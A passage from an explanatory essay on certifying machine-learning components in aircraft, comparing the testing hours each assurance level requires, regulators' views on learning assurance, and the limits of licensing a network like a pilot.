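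The limit at Level C is close to the point where testing becomes impractical. The table applies the rule for failure-free testing to the maximum failure rate usually associated with each level.

| Assurance level | Usual ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A hundred jets, each flying the average 2,550 hours a year, would complete the Level C test in about 14 months. A developer could therefore, in principle, measure the failure rate at Levels C and D, and learning assurance would help make the measurement trustworthy. The authorities did not derive their limit this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute it to limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

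At Level A, the process itself would have to justify believing that the component contains no dangerous fault, as development assurance does for code. Learning assurance supports that belief much less, because a component can complete the process with known errors. SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified, but also that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means good enough to meet the requirement. A sign reader that gets one sign in 100 wrong is correct by that definition, since its requirement allows five.

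Learning assurance also lacks DO-178C's track record. An observer with no other information should give the first product of a new method a 50% chance of success, by the earlier rule for a method that has produced *n* successful systems.

Regulators do not claim to have closed this gap. EASA insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", that the evidence must be proportionate to the risk, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It expects developers to add other safety measures where they cannot fully understand a model's internal logic. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the combined measures aim for confidence equivalent to that of conventional development.

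Even a long list of completed objectives would not satisfy critics of process-based evidence, such as the National Research Council, and Bloomfield and Rushby would still ask for an understanding of the network's internal design. The FAA has a related objection to the joint standard, that a well-documented process can still produce a bad model. But measuring the finished model, as the FAA prefers, would again require the three billion hours of testing.

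Learning assurance is therefore good practice that catches mistakes, such as the wrong labels in the runway-sign project. It can support a measured failure rate at Levels C and D, but not yet a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a component that has to interpret camera images.

### A licence for the network?

Some people propose licensing learned components the way authorities license pilots. The authority sets a minimum amount of experience, an examiner watches the candidate handle a sample of normal and emergency situations, and further checks follow throughout the pilot's career. The process doesn't involve tracing the pilot's decisions to written requirements or measuring how much of the pilot's brain the examination exercised.

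Airline pilots in the United States generally need 1,500 flight hours. If a component flew 1,500 hours without a dangerous failure, we could be 95% confident only that it fails less than once in 500 hours. Examiners can trust pilots on so little evidence because they know a great deal about people. Someone who has landed safely at ten airports will very probably recognise the runway at the eleventh. Examiners have no comparable knowledge of how a network will behave in conditions it wasn't tested in.

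One principle in the FAA's roadmap is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because it malfunctions in notably different ways from a person. The FAA also wants the designer to remain responsible, and licensing the network would make that responsibility less clear.

Another problem is that every copy of a network has the same blind spots. Suppose one pilot in 1,000 has a dangerous blind spot that the examination misses. Among 1,000 captains, about one has it, and the other pilot in that cockpit probably does not. If a network installed in 1,000 aircraft has a one in 1,000 chance of such a blind spot, the average number of affected aircraft is also one, but either all of them have it or none do. A second copy in the same cockpit would not help, and a spell of unusual weather could trigger the blind spot in many aircraft within days.

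One advantage of shared faults is that every copy provides evidence about the same model. A thousand jets, each flying the average 2,550 hours a year, would together fly 2.55 million hours in that time, more than a hundred times what a pilot flies in a career. If the network never failed dangerously in those hours, we could be 95% confident that it does so less than once in 850,000 hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is almost 1,200 times stricter.
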